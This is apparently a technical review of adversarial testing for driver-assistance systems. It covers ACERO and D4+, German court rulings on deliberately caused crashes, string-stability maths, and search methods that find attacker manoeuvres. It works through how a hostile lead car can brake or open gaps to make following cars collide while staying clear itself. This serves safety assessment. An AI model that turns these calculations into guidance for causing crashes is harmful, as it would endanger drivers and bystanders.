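ACERO tests one requirement at a time, because a manoeuvre that pushes the victim vehicle out of its lane may not bring it closer to another car.

A car can violate a safety requirement without crashing. In one set of tests, the victim vehicle left its lane 63 times but hit something only six times. The TTC conditions can be even stricter. Like the MathWorks braking rule, they compare TTC with the time needed to stop from the car's own speed, so a car can violate them when gentle braking would still prevent a collision. The conditions give the search a target, but an assessor should report crashes separately from violations.

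The list has a more serious gap for automatic emergency braking (AEB), because none of the seven requirements concerns the car behind the victim vehicle. If an attacker provokes an emergency stop and a third party hits the victim from behind, the victim may still have met all seven. The *D4+* goal does count this crash, because it covers every pair of cars behind the attacker. An assessor who uses ACERO's list for AEB should add a requirement on the distance to following traffic.

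### What "low liability" means in law

Song and colleagues based their definition of low liability on obeying signals and keeping to the correct lane because those rules are consistent across countries. A driver who obeys them looks less suspicious, but that does not make it lawful to cause a crash on purpose.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH) ruled on this directly in BGH (1999). A man had deliberately caused ten crashes over six years to claim insurance money. In seven of them he signalled left approaching a junction, then braked early for a petrol station just before it. The drivers behind expected him to turn at the junction and ran into him. In another he braked hard for a traffic light that had just turned yellow. The lower court had sentenced him to three years and three months in prison for dangerous interference with road traffic and fraud, and the BGH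 upheld the convictions.

The court accepted that much of this driving might have looked correct to an observer, but held that braking, accelerating or turning is still a crime when the driver does it to exploit another person's inattention or misjudgement and cause a crash. A driver who obeys every rule and merely hopes for a crash, or accepts that one may happen, does not commit this offence, because convicting that driver would punish a thought. BGH (2012) again treated deliberately causing a rear-end crash as creating an obstacle under the same law.

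The simulated hostile driver, who brakes to make other cars collide, is much closer to the convicted man than to the driver who merely hopes. In the German case, the other drivers hit the defendant's own car, but the court's reasoning depended on his purpose, and an attacker who stays clear of the crash has the same purpose.

In the 1999 case, the lower court inferred intent largely from the number of crashes and their similarity. An attacker who repeats a manoeuvre on many identical cars therefore adds to the evidence of intent each time.

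People other than the driver can also be convicted. BGH (2023) upheld the conviction of a passenger who had supplied the car and directed his brother to the intended victim, whom the brother then drove at. The court held that this offence doesn't require the offender to be at the wheel. The passenger was in the car throughout, so the case does not settle whether someone who only writes the attacker's software could be convicted. Other countries may also have different rules.

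An assessor should treat "low liability" as a description of how conspicuous a manoeuvre is, and should not exclude more conspicuous attacks on that basis, because some attackers will not care about being caught.

Automatic rules for assigning fault have a related weakness. Zhang and colleagues reward their attacker only when the victim vehicle is responsible for the crash, and penalise the attacker for its own crashes. When neither car is crossing a lane marking, they hold the rear car responsible. This is sensible for ordinary traffic, but under this rule the drivers who ran into the German fraudster would have been at fault. A search that uses the rule can still find useful cases where a vehicle fails to keep a safe distance, provided its assignments of fault are not treated as legal judgments.

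### How strict the limits should be

Each added limit removes some manoeuvres from the search. If the attacker can still cause a crash, the finding is more realistic, and an attacker under fewer limits could cause the same crash. But if the search finds no crash, a real attacker might still cause one with a manoeuvre that the limits excluded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their limits narrow the range of attacks they can find.

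The result of the AEB stopping calculation depends heavily on the limit set for the attacker's braking. With a 1.5-second threshold, the largest safe closing speed was 15 m/s when the moving lead car braked at 4 m/s², but only 3 m/s when it braked at 8 m/s². An assessor who caps the attacker at 4 m/s² could find no failures in a system that fails easily under harder braking.

Rules about which crashes count have the same effect as limits on the attacker. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, count a crash against the system only if a reference driver, a model of a careful and competent human, would have avoided it. Under their main model of this driver, 88.7% of the crashes they generated in city traffic qualify. Crashes that fail such a test are better kept in the record under a separate heading, because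 a different reference driver might have avoided them.

Assumptions about the victim vehicle need the same care. Capito and colleagues can guarantee that their attacker will trap the victim from certain starting positions, but only if the victim stays within assumed limits on its acceleration and path. In their simulations, some cars escaped through extreme swerves that the model did not allow for. They count the victim as trapped when the two vehicles come within a chosen distance of each other, and a larger distance makes trapping easier but a real collision less likely.

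It is probably best to search several times, starting with the strictest limits and relaxing them one at a time. The assessor can then report the mildest behaviour that causes a crash, which is much more informative than a single pass or fail. Each search needs more simulations than the one before, because looser limits give the program more possibilities to cover. Without the extra simulations, the program may find no crash only because it ran out of time.

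### What to write down before testing

Fixing these choices before the first run stops the assessor from adjusting the definition of failure to suit the results.

- The attacker's knowledge: the victim's software version and settings, what the attacker can measure while driving, and whether the attacker reacts to the victim or replays a fixed trajectory.
- The attacker's controls: the vehicle model, starting positions and speeds, and the greatest acceleration, deceleration and steering, in physical units.
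- The attacker's limits: the traffic laws to obey and the country they come from, the smallest acceptable gap on each side, and whether light contact is acceptable.
- The victim vehicle: which systems are on, the following distance, what its human driver does, and any limit on evasive manoeuvres.
- The failure: which pairs of road users count, including traffic behind the victim, and whether a near miss is enough.
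- The measurements: distances from bumper to bumper, the safe distance for each pair, and the period that each part of the goal covers, including time after the first crash.
- The robustness formula, the meaning of positive, negative and zero values, and a separate measure of severity.
- The comparison run, with the attacker vehicle driving normally or absent.
- The reference driver for judging whether a crash was avoidable.
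- The order in which to relax the limits, and the number of simulations at each step.

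## Why a safe gap around the attacker does not protect other cars

A safe gap between two cars does not ensure a safe gap between the next two. When an attacker vehicle brakes and the victim vehicle responds in time, those two cars do not collide, but the driver behind the victim must then react to the victim's braking. That driver starts braking later, has a different gap and may have weaker brakes.

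If the attacker and the last car move the same way however hard the victim brakes, the total free road between them doesn't depend on the victim's braking. Every metre the victim gains in front by braking harder is therefore lost from the gap behind. Harder braking helps the last driver only if it makes that driver brake sooner.

It makes little difference to the last driver whether the attacker keeps a safe distance from the victim or the victim's designer has guaranteed that the victim will. A distance-keeping rule makes the victim respond to the attacker's motion, which the attacker chooses. If the rule produces full braking in some situation, an attacker can create that situation and endanger the traffic behind the victim. The *D4+* goal therefore covers the attacker's gap separately from the gaps between other pairs of cars.

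### Three cars at 25 m/s

Suppose three cars are travelling in one lane at 25 m/s. The attacker is in front, the victim is 20 metres behind it, and the third car is 25 metres behind the victim. The victim's automatic emergency braking (AEB) triggers at a time to collision (TTC) of 1.5 seconds and brakes at 9 m/s² until the car stops. The victim's driver does nothing. The third car's driver reacts 1.5 seconds after the victim starts to brake, then brakes at 7 m/s². For simplicity, all brakes reach full strength instantly.

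The attacker brakes at 4 m/s². As in the earlier two-car example, AEB triggers two seconds later, when the gap is down to 12 metres. The victim never gets closer than 5.6 metres to the attacker.

For the third car, let s be the time since the victim began to brake. Once the third driver is braking too, the gap between them is

25 − 4.5s² + 3.5(s − 1.5)²

The gap between the third car and the victim reaches zero at s = 2.52 seconds, before the victim has stopped. The third car is still travelling at 17.8 m/s and the victim at 2.3 m/s, so they collide at a relative speed of 15.5 m/s, or 56 km/h.

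| Time since the attacker began braking | Attacker's speed | Victim's speed | Third car's speed | Gap in front of victim | Gap behind victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 20 m | 25 m |
| 2.0 s | 17 m/s | 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 12 m | 25 m |
| 3.5 s | 11 m/s | 11.5 m/s | 25 m/s | 5.6 m | 14.9 m |
| 4.5 s | 6.9 m/s | 2.3 m/s | 17.8 m/s | 7.7 m | 0 m |

When the crash happens, the victim has almost 8 metres of clear road ahead and the attacker is still moving, so the victim's system has worked if it is judged only by the gap to the attacker.

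Earlier, gentler braking would have prevented the crash. If the victim had braked at 4 m/s², the gap behind it would have shrunk by 4.5 metres before the third driver reacted, and the closing speed would have reached 6 m/s. The third driver, braking 3 m/s² harder than the victim, would have used another 6 metres of the gap matching the victim's speed, for a total of 10.5 of the 25 metres available. The victim would also have been safe, stopping 7.5 metres behind the attacker if it had started braking half a second after the attacker did and at the same rate.

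When the victim instead makes an emergency stop, the third driver needs a gap of about 47 metres. This is the 37.5 metres covered while reacting, plus 44.6 metres of braking, minus the 34.7 metres in which the victim stops. The late trigger gives the third driver two seconds less warning and makes the eventual braking much harder.

### What would prevent this crash

The result depends on several assumptions that an assessor can vary one at a time.

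| Change to the example | Result behind the victim |
|---|---|
| None | Crash at 15.5 m/s |
| AEB eases to 4 m/s² once the victim has matched the attacker's speed | Crash at 10.3 m/s |
| The attacker stops braking when AEB triggers, and AEB releases once the speeds match | No crash; at least 12 m left |
| The third car has the same AEB as the victim, and its driver does nothing | Crash at 11.5 m/s |
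| The victim has no AEB, and its driver brakes at 7 m/s² after 1.5 seconds | Crash at 10.5 m/s |
| The third driver reacts in 0.6 seconds | No crash, by a few centimetres |
| The third car follows at two seconds, or 50 m | No crash; 2.6 m left |
| The third driver reacts to the attacker's brake lights instead of the victim's | No crash; the gap never falls below 25 m |

The rule for releasing the brakes can matter as much as the rule for applying them. If the attacker brakes only until AEB triggers, a system that releases the brakes once the attacker's and victim's speeds match leaves the third driver plenty of room. A system that keeps braking to a standstill would still cause the 15.5 m/s crash, even though the attacker would by then be about 20 metres ahead of the victim.

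Fitting the third car with the same AEB makes the crash less severe but doesn't prevent it. The third car starts braking later than the victim, and while both cars brake at 9 m/s², the closing speed between them stays constant until the victim stops.

The attack also works when an ordinary human is driving the victim's car, though the crash is milder. Part of the danger therefore comes from the one-second gap behind the victim, whether a person or an automated system does the braking. If the driver behind can see past the victim's car, they avoid the problem completely, but a van or truck in its place would block their view.

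Two of the simplifications limit where the example applies. With a brake delay of 0.3 seconds, the victim would miss the attacker by only about 1 metre, so a victim with a slightly slower system would hit the attacker and the attack would fail. A victim using adaptive cruise control (ACC) would also normally begin to slow before the AEB threshold, so the example best fits a car whose driver is in control but not paying attention.

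### How a gentle disturbance grows

An attacker can use adaptive cruise control (ACC) to cause a crash without hard braking. The risk depends on whether the line of cars is string stable, meaning that a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes back through the line. If the line is not string stable, a driver several cars back may have to slow a lot when the front driver slows only a little.

The cars that Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues simulated use a simple ACC rule that tries to hold a fixed distance:

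acceleration = Kp × (gap − set distance) + Kv × (speed of car in front − own speed)

Kp is the strength of the response to an error in the gap, and Kv is the strength of the response to a difference in speed. Suppose that the front car moves slightly forwards and backwards around its steady position in a smooth wave. The next car then moves in a wave of the same frequency but a different size. The ratio of the two sizes is the gain, G. Putting the wave into the ACC rule gives

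G² = (Kp² + Kv²ω²) / ((Kp − ω²)² + Kv²ω²)

where ω is the frequency of the wave in radians per second. The disturbance grows if the top of this fraction is larger than the bottom. The term Kv²ω² appears in both, so it cancels, and the condition for growth becomes Kp² > (Kp − ω²)². This is true for every frequency at which

ω² < 2Kp

A positive Kp therefore always leaves some disturbances that grow. A larger Kv can reduce the growth but cannot remove it.

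With Kp = 0.2 per second squared and Kv = 0.5 per second, every wave with a cycle longer than about 10 seconds grows. A wave with a cycle of about 17 seconds grows the most, by a factor of 1.39 at each car, so after three cars it is 2.7 times its original size.

The errors in the gaps grow by the same factor from one gap to the next, so the gap directly behind the attacker is the safest in the line, and the attacker can stay safe while cars further back collide. Suppose the set distance is 7 metres and the gap behind the attacker varies by 4 metres either way, so it never falls below 3 metres. The next gap varies by 5.6 metres and falls to 1.4. The one after that would have to vary by 7.8 metres, which is more than the set distance, so the last two cars collide.

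The attacker in this calculation changes its speed by only about 2 m/s either way and never accelerates or brakes harder than 0.8 m/s², so a limit on hard braking, like the one in ACERO, would not exclude it. The calculation assumes that the wave has continued long enough to settle and that the cars always follow the same rule. But the simulated cars in *D4+* switch to ordinary cruise control when the gap opens up, so the formula explains the mechanism but can't predict each of their crashes.

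*Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2017) describes two early platoon studies by Gerdes, Dadras and their colleagues in which the attacker is one car in a line using adaptive cruise control (ACC) and manipulates only its own motion. In one study the attacker made neighbouring cars use much more energy, and in the other it made the whole line unstable.

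### Why a time gap helps

Most commercial ACC systems try to hold a time gap, so the distance they aim for gets shorter as they slow down. A following car then doesn't have to brake harder than the car in front just to restore the original distance. If h is the time gap, the rule becomes:

acceleration = Kp × (gap − standstill distance − h × own speed) + Kv × (speed of car in front − own speed)

The same calculation now shows that no disturbance grows if

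Kp·h² + 2Kv·h ≥ 2

Setting h to zero gives the fixed-distance rule, which cannot meet this condition. With Kp = 0.2 and Kv = 0.5, the smallest sufficient time gap is about 1.53 seconds. At 25 m/s that is 38 metres, plus the distance the cars keep at a standstill.

This agrees with the general test in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025). The test uses the sensitivity of a car's acceleration to the gap (a), to its own speed (b) and to the speed of the car in front (c). Small disturbances do not grow if b² − c² ≥ 2a, provided that a is positive and b is negative. Substituting the time-gap rule gives the condition above. *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Vehicles* (Wang, Shang and Stern, 2024) uses a stability criterion for the same rule that also reduces to this condition.

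Delay makes the condition harder to meet. If the car receives its measurements of the gap and the speed of the car ahead half a second late, the time gap in the example has to rise from 1.53 to at least 2.06 seconds. For slow disturbances, a delay has nearly the same effect as shortening the time gap by the same amount. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, the international ACC standard ISO 15622 covers time gaps from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, so a time gap within that range does not guarantee that a line of cars is stable.

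Some designers accept that disturbances grow along a line of cars in return for short gaps. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) simulates lines of 30 identical cars to find where the growing disturbance reaches physical limits, and uses the result to decide how long a line can safely be. If that calculation assumed only ordinary disturbances, it would overestimate the safe length of a line with an attacker at the front.

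### What road tests have found

In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. Each test car used ACC to follow a lead car through a series of planned speed changes. The researchers fitted the time-gap rule, with a delay, to the recorded speeds. All seven cars were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following settings.

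They checked the result by placing seven identical cars behind a lead car, all at the shortest setting. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each following car slowed more than the one in front, and the last lost about 25 mph. That took it below the minimum speed for its ACC, which switched off and returned control to the driver. On average, the speed loss grew by about 23% per car. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would lose only 21 mph, so it probably understates the instability.

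For stability, Kp·h² + 2Kv·h should be at least 2. The fitted values give only 0.30 to 0.59 at the shortest settings and 0.56 to 0.89 at the longest. These figures leave out the delay, which would make the cars less stable. The longer settings helped less than their time gaps suggest because all seven cars also responded more weakly to speed differences at those settings. In the model used for the seven-car line, Kv fell from 0.338 to 0.167.

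Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021) found a more favourable result for long gaps in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*. They drove ten production cars of various makes in a line on a Hungarian test track. In tests starting from 30 or 40 km/h, the lead car braked at about 3 m/s² to a lower speed and then accelerated again. Across 33 such disturbances, the typical change in speed more than doubled between the first following car and the last at the short gap setting, stayed about the same at the medium setting, and fell by roughly half at the long one.

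The difference in time gaps probably explains much of the disagreement. At 30 km/h, the long setting in the Hungarian tests could exceed four seconds, while the longest settings in Gunter and colleagues' fitted models were 1.7 to 2.1 seconds. Ciuffo and colleagues also used a more lenient definition of stability, which compares the last car with the first following car and allows some growth in between. Drivers cannot assume that the long setting will be as stable on a motorway as it was at 30 km/h.

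On a second track, the lead car tried to hold a steady speed, and the disturbance came from changes in the road's slope. Where a downhill slope turned uphill, the first car slowed to 26 km/h, but at the short setting the last one slowed to almost 10 km/h. Because a hill can cause a large disturbance at the back of a line, an assessor who sees one needs the comparison run without an attacker to tell whether an attack caused it.

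None of the ten cars crashed, though drivers or AEB had to intervene several times. Ciuffo and colleagues caution that some of these interventions may have been unnecessary. They also estimate that a typical ACC system takes 1 to 1.5 seconds to respond, which is not much faster than a human driver.

Tests in other settings had similar results. Knoop, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Platoon of SAE Level-2 Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, drove seven cars with ACC and lane centring for almost 500 km on Dutch roads, using the closest following setting. They concluded that such systems were unsuitable for lines of more than three or four cars. Ciuffo and colleagues report that the trip's most dangerous moments came when the lead car slowed, sped up and slowed again. In the same year AA4CC, a research group at the Czech Technical University, recruited owners of ACC cars to drive in a line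 along a two-kilometre airport taxiway, and also found string instability.

No lead driver in these tests was trying to find the worst possible disturbance, so a hostile driver who had studied the system might cause one that grows more than theirs did. But the researchers assembled long lines of ACC cars, which an attacker would have to find in ordinary traffic.

### Newer cars and the human comparison

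Electric cars may follow more safely than the cars in the earliest tests. Geffen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, reanalysed about 40 hours of recordings from OpenACC, a public collection of European ACC experiments. When they matched cases in which the car in front had behaved similarly, electric cars had over 85% fewer critical safety events than combustion cars, even though they followed more closely. Electric motors respond quickly, and regenerative braking can slow the car smoothly. But the sample contained 269 pairs with an electric follower and only 57 with a combustion one, and comparing separate pairs does not show whether a disturbance grows as it passes down a line of cars.

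Another improvement is to let a car respond to more than the vehicle directly ahead. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022) found that radar monitoring of two vehicles ahead could make ACC string stable in a wide range of scenarios, without communication between cars. *Experimental investigation of the multianticipation mechanism* (2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, however, found a smaller benefit in a production car that reacted to one vehicle beyond its leader. String stability improved by only about 10%, although the smallest TTC doubled when the feature was active. The feature could therefore prevent many collisions between neighbouring cars while still passing most of the disturbance back to the next driver.

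Human drivers are string unstable too. Korbmacher and colleagues describe an experiment in which 22 people driving around a circular track produced a traffic jam with no obstacle or outside disturbance. It is less certain whether ACC is worse than human driving. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) simulated human drivers and a commercial ACC system at nearly the same average speed, about 45 km/h. Speed varied more with ACC, with a standard deviation of 47.3 km/h compared with 26.8 km/h for the human drivers.

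That comparison rests on one ACC system, and the acceleration it reports for the ACC cars is implausibly high. Their root-mean-square acceleration was 8.48 m/s², which is close to continuous emergency braking, so the model was probably operating well outside the conditions in which it describes real cars. Gunter and colleagues, who measured the instability directly, say that commercial ACC could still amplify disturbances less than human drivers do.

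### When the growth does not lead to a crash

An attacker who relies on this growth needs several ACC cars in a row. If a third of all cars were using ACC and were spread randomly through traffic, only one in 27 groups of three consecutive cars would be all ACC. Such groups also break up. Knoop and colleagues got permission to stay in the left lane and exceed the speed limit so that they could keep their seven cars together, but they still found this difficult in busy traffic.

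A single car that keeps a long gap can absorb much of the disturbance. Korbmacher and colleagues cite an experiment with 21 cars on a circular track, in which traffic became noticeably smoother once one car used an automatic controller with a large time gap. An attentive human driver who leaves plenty of room could have a similar effect, but one who reacts late could make the disturbance worse.

The growth also stops when cars reach their acceleration or braking limits, but this may not make them safer. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* limits the acceleration and braking that its ACC model can request to 3 m/s², in line with the comfort limits of commercial systems. When a car needs to brake harder than its limit, it slows less than the rule requires and the gap closes faster. The driver or AEB then has to intervene. If AEB intervenes late, the next car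 back faces the same hard braking as the third car in the earlier example.

### Hidden obstacles and sideways movement

An attacker can also stay safe by leaving the lane. If the attacker has been blocking the victim's view of a stopped car, the victim may see that car only when the attacker moves aside. At 25 m/s, a victim that brakes at 9 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds needs about 42 metres to stop. If the stopped car comes into view at 40 metres, the victim hits it at about 6 m/s. The attack fails if the victim follows far enough back, if its sensors can see past the attacker, or if it has room to steer around the obstacle. The attacker must also find or arrange an obstacle.

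A fourth route is to make the victim move sideways. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side. If the attacker drifts towards it and the victim's software moves half a metre away, only 0.35 metres remain on the other side, where there may be a cyclist, a barrier or another car. The victim keeps its distance from the attacker but endangers a third party, just as it does when it brakes. This cannot happen to a car whose automatic system controls only speed. The attack also fails if the space on the far side is empty, or if the software slows down instead of moving over when that space is occupied.

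## Searching for crashes in a line of following cars

A hand calculation covers only one braking pattern at one speed and one spacing, so an assessor can easily miss a harmful pattern that falls between the ones they try. A search program controls the attacker vehicle in hundreds or thousands of simulated runs, scores each run and uses the scores to choose what to try next.

Salgado, Quijano, Fremont and Cardenas took this approach in *Fuzzing malicious driving behavior to find vulnerabilities in collision avoidance systems* (2022). Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many varied inputs until some make it fail. The input here was the attacker's braking. According to Song and colleagues, the program could vary only the braking's start time, duration and intensity, and the attacker did not have to obey traffic laws. The score rose when the attacker stayed far from other vehicles and when the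 victim vehicle came close to them.

Later papers differ on which system the 2022 study tested. Song and colleagues call it a collision avoidance component, which sounds like automatic emergency braking (AEB), but Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues describe the study as an attack on adaptive cruise control (ACC). The second account is probably more reliable, because Cardenas is an author of both that paper and the 2022 study. An assessor should therefore not cite the study as evidence about AEB.

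Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues add that the search found successful attacks, but that limiting the attacker to braking was too restrictive. Their group then let the attacker also accelerate, first in fixed patterns (*D4*, 2024) and then freely (*D4+*, 2025). The 2022 study and *D4+* both used cross-entropy search and Bayesian optimisation, and a 2026 study added reinforcement learning.

### A small braking problem

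Suppose three cars travel in one lane at 20 m/s, with 8 metres between each car and the next. The attacker, in front, brakes at 4 m/s² for x seconds and then holds its new speed. Car 1 copies the attacker's motion half a second later, and car 2 copies car 1's motion one second later. The search program chooses x, from 0 to 5 seconds.

Each follower loses a distance equal to its delay multiplied by the drop in speed. The drop is 4x m/s, so the gap behind the attacker shrinks by 2x metres and the gap between cars 1 and 2 shrinks by 4x metres. With a safe distance of 2 metres, and as long as car 1 has not reached the attacker, the robustness value of the two-part goal is

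the smaller of 4x − 6 and 6 − 2x

The first expression measures progress towards a crash between the followers, and the second measures the attacker's own safety. The value is positive when x is between 1.5 and 3 seconds and highest at 2 seconds, when cars 1 and 2 just touch. The search program receives only a score at the end of each run, not this formula.

**Cross-entropy search** draws several values of x at random, keeps the best and draws the next batch near them. Suppose the first five values are 0.5, 1.7, 2.5, 3.3 and 4.6 seconds, and they score −4, +0.8, +1, −0.6 and −2. The program keeps 1.7 and 2.5, which have an average of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and draws the next five from a bell curve with that centre and spread. About 92% of such draws succeed, compared with 30% of draws spread evenly from 0 to 5.

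The method works well when simulations take little compute, since each round needs enough runs to show where the good values lie. In a small batch, one lucky result can shift the bell curve to the wrong place, and later rounds may never return to the regions it moved away from.

**Bayesian optimisation** chooses one run at a time. It fits a model to the scores so far, and the model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every value of x. After runs at 0.5, 2.5 and 4.6 seconds, the prediction is highest near 2.5, and the uncertainty is large in the untested stretch below it. The program might try 1.8 seconds next, which scores +1.2, and then 2.1, which scores +1.8. After these five runs, it is within a tenth of a second of the best value of x.

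Because it needs few runs, the method suits problems where each simulation is slow and the attacker has only a few numbers to choose. With many numbers, the program needs far more runs before the model is accurate. A sudden jump in the score, such as one caused by a controller changing mode, can also cause errors in a model designed for smooth changes.

**Reinforcement learning** produces a rule for driving instead of a value of x. Every fraction of a second, the program uses the current speeds and gaps to decide whether to brake. Its decisions are close to random at first. Each run ends with a reward, and training makes the decisions that led to high rewards more likely.

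Reinforcement learning takes many runs, but the rule it trains can adapt to new conditions. If the cars start 12 metres apart instead of 8, braking for 2 seconds leaves 4 metres between cars 1 and 2, and the attack fails. A trained rule that responds to the gaps can brake for longer. Reinforcement learning therefore suits an attacker who reacts to the victim, while the other two methods are simpler for finding a trajectory to replay.

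### Fixed braking patterns

The *D4* and *D4+* experiments put four cars in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with the attacker in front. The search ran in VerifAI, a tool Dreossi and colleagues designed to test AI-based systems in simulation, including by searching for violations of temporal-logic specifications.

In *D4*, the attacker followed one of two patterns. The search adjusted three numbers in the persistent pattern and six in the intermittent pattern, where they set the strength and timing of two separate bursts. The cars aimed for 20 m/s and a set bumper-to-bumper gap of 2 to 9 metres. The table gives the runs in which two followers collided and the attacker escaped.

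| Pattern and search method | Crashes | Crashes between cars 1 and 2 | Average speed difference at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent, Bayesian optimisation | 246 | 155 (63%) | 8.9 km/h |
| Persistent, cross-entropy | 185 | 112 (61%) | 8.7 km/h |
| Intermittent, Bayesian optimisation | 178 | 82 (46%) | 6.7 km/h |
| Intermittent, cross-entropy | 169 | 83 (49%) | 5.9 km/h |

Each search had 100 runs per configuration. If the researchers tested every whole metre from 2 to 9, each row covers 800 runs, and the success rates range from 21% to 31%. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues say the intermittent pattern tends to crash cars 2 and 3, but the counts are close to an even split.

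Most of the impacts were mild. Bayesian optimisation found the worst one with the persistent pattern, at a speed difference of 25 km/h. Crash energy rises with the square of that difference, so this crash had about eight times the energy of an average one for the same pattern and method. It was still much milder than the 56 km/h collision in the earlier AEB example.

The attacks succeeded mostly at set distances of 5 to 7 metres. At shorter distances, car 1 often hit the attacker. The next table shows how many runs out of 100 ended that way.

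| Pattern and search method | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent, Bayesian optimisation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 9 |
| Persistent, cross-entropy | 100 | 99 | 96 | 32 |
| Intermittent, Bayesian optimisation | 84 | 89 | 90 | 0 |
| Intermittent, cross-entropy | 40 | 33 | 32 | 0 |

The small braking problem follows the same pattern. When the cars start 4 metres apart, only braking times between 0.5 and 1 second succeed, and anything longer brings car 1 too close to the attacker. At 12 metres, every braking time between 2.5 and 5 seconds succeeds. At 22 metres, none does, because the attacker stops before the second gap has shrunk enough. Very short gaps therefore protect the followers from this attacker only by making the attacker likely to be hit, which would not deter an attacker who does not mind a collision.

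The counts for the intermittent pattern under cross-entropy search are harder to interpret. At 3 metres, car 1 hit the attacker in 33 of 100 runs and no one crashed in another 27, which leaves 40 runs unexplained. If those 40 were successful attacks, they would contradict the researchers' statement that few attacks succeed below 5 metres. The persistent pattern gives much clearer evidence about short gaps, since the attacker was hit in almost every run at 2 to 4 metres.

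### Free throttle and braking

In *D4+*, the search sets the throttle or brake directly. A command for every instant would be far too many numbers to search, so the program chooses one every few seconds and fills in the rest with a smooth curve. The curve never goes beyond the chosen commands, so the attacker's commands stay within the permitted range.

The researchers widened the tests to set distances of 3 to 15 metres and target speeds of 20, 25 and 30 m/s. They also started some attacks with every car at rest, as when a line moves off from a traffic light. The percentages below are shares of each row's total.

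| Start and search method | 20 m/s | 25 m/s | 30 m/s | Total crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At rest, Bayesian optimisation | 467 (29%) | 473 (30%) | 654 (41%) | 1,594 |
| At rest, cross-entropy | 122 (33%) | 77 (21%) | 170 (46%) | 369 |
| At speed, Bayesian optimisation | 664 (36%) | 619 (34%) | 557 (30%) | 1,840 |
| At speed, cross-entropy | 244 (28%) | 281 (32%) | 344 (40%) | 869 |

*D4+* gives 28.87% for the 77 crashes in the second row, but 77 of 369 is 20.9%. With the correct figure, cross-entropy search from rest was clearly least successful at the middle speed. Higher speed did not always help the attacker either, since Bayesian optimisation found fewer crashes at 30 m/s than at 20 m/s when the cars were already at speed.

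If the tests again covered every whole metre, each row represents 3,900 runs, and Bayesian optimisation succeeded in 41% of runs from rest and 47% at speed, compared with 9% and 22% for cross-entropy search. Comparing these rates with the *D4* rates would not show how much the extra freedom helped, because the distances and speeds also changed.

Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues suggest that Bayesian optimisation did better because it converges faster and works well with few variables, and because 100 runs are too few for cross-entropy search. The second reason is more convincing, because Bayesian optimisation's lead grew with the free attacker, which has more variables to choose than the persistent pattern's three.

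Most successes came at set distances of 7 to 9 metres, a little longer than with the fixed patterns. The attacker did worst at 11 metres or more, and the researchers suggest set distances in that range as a defence. They also state that the controller avoids every collision at 14 metres or more, which they tested only with free patterns. At the tested speeds, a car covers any of these gaps in under a second.

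### Why opening a gap works

In each condition that produced many crashes, the researchers grouped the successful manoeuvres by shape and found only two or three groups. In most of them, the attacker opens a gap, lets the followers speed up, and then brakes hard. If no crash follows, it repeats the sequence. When the line starts from rest, the attacker brakes briefly before pulling away.

The controller's published rule helps explain this. Each follower switches between ordinary cruise control, which aims for the target speed and ignores the car in front, and ACC, which responds to the gap. A car in cruise control switches to ACC only when the gap shrinks to the set distance. Pulling away therefore puts car 1 into cruise control, where it accelerates regardless of what the attacker does next.

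Suppose car 1 is closing on the attacker at 10 m/s when the gap reaches a set distance of 7 metres. If the attacker then holds a constant speed, car 1 must brake at 7.1 m/s² or more to avoid contact. With a set distance of 14 metres, 3.6 m/s² is enough. Car 2, following close behind, has to respond to however hard car 1 needs to brake.

Another weakness of the rule is that a car travelling slightly above its target speed stays in cruise control, even inside the set distance, until it has slowed down. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues do not say how many crashes involved this condition. A production ACC system that begins to slow earlier might resist the same manoeuvre, so these success rates may not apply to ACC in general. Emergency braking, which the simulated controller lacks, could also prevent some of the low-speed impacts or move the danger to a car further back.

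The search often produced attacks that used full throttle or full braking. ACERO's limit of 0.6 on each command would exclude those attacks, and *D4+* sets no speed limit for the attacker. A new search with limits on both commands and speed would show whether a milder attack of the same shape still works.

### Adding lane changes

Chang and colleagues compared cross-entropy search with reinforcement learning in a single lane of cars and on a multi-lane highway. The followers used ACC with MOBIL, a standard model of when drivers change lanes. The attacker could steer as well as accelerate and brake.

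The attacker learns through soft actor-critic, a method that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate the reward that will follow. The method also rewards some randomness, so that the attacker keeps trying new actions. The attacker's input is a list of 346 numbers, including lidar measurements. During a run, the attacker receives small rewards for moving forward and for speed, and at the end it receives one reward for success or another for failure.

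This reward makes the robustness value much less useful, because a near miss earns the same final reward as a run that came nowhere near a crash. The rewards for speed also discourage braking, which is nearly the only tactic an attacker has in a single lane. Chang and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy search benefited there from a template that already steered it towards useful behaviour.

The table gives averages over four repeats of 1,000 runs. A counter-example is a run in which the attacker succeeds. The hourly rates follow from the counts and the time per run.

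| Measure | Single lane, cross-entropy | Single lane, learning | Multi-lane, cross-entropy | Multi-lane, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-examples per 1,000 runs | 528 | 104 | 118 | 155 |
| Seconds per run | 3.6 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Counter-examples per hour | 528 | 51 | 193 | 77 |
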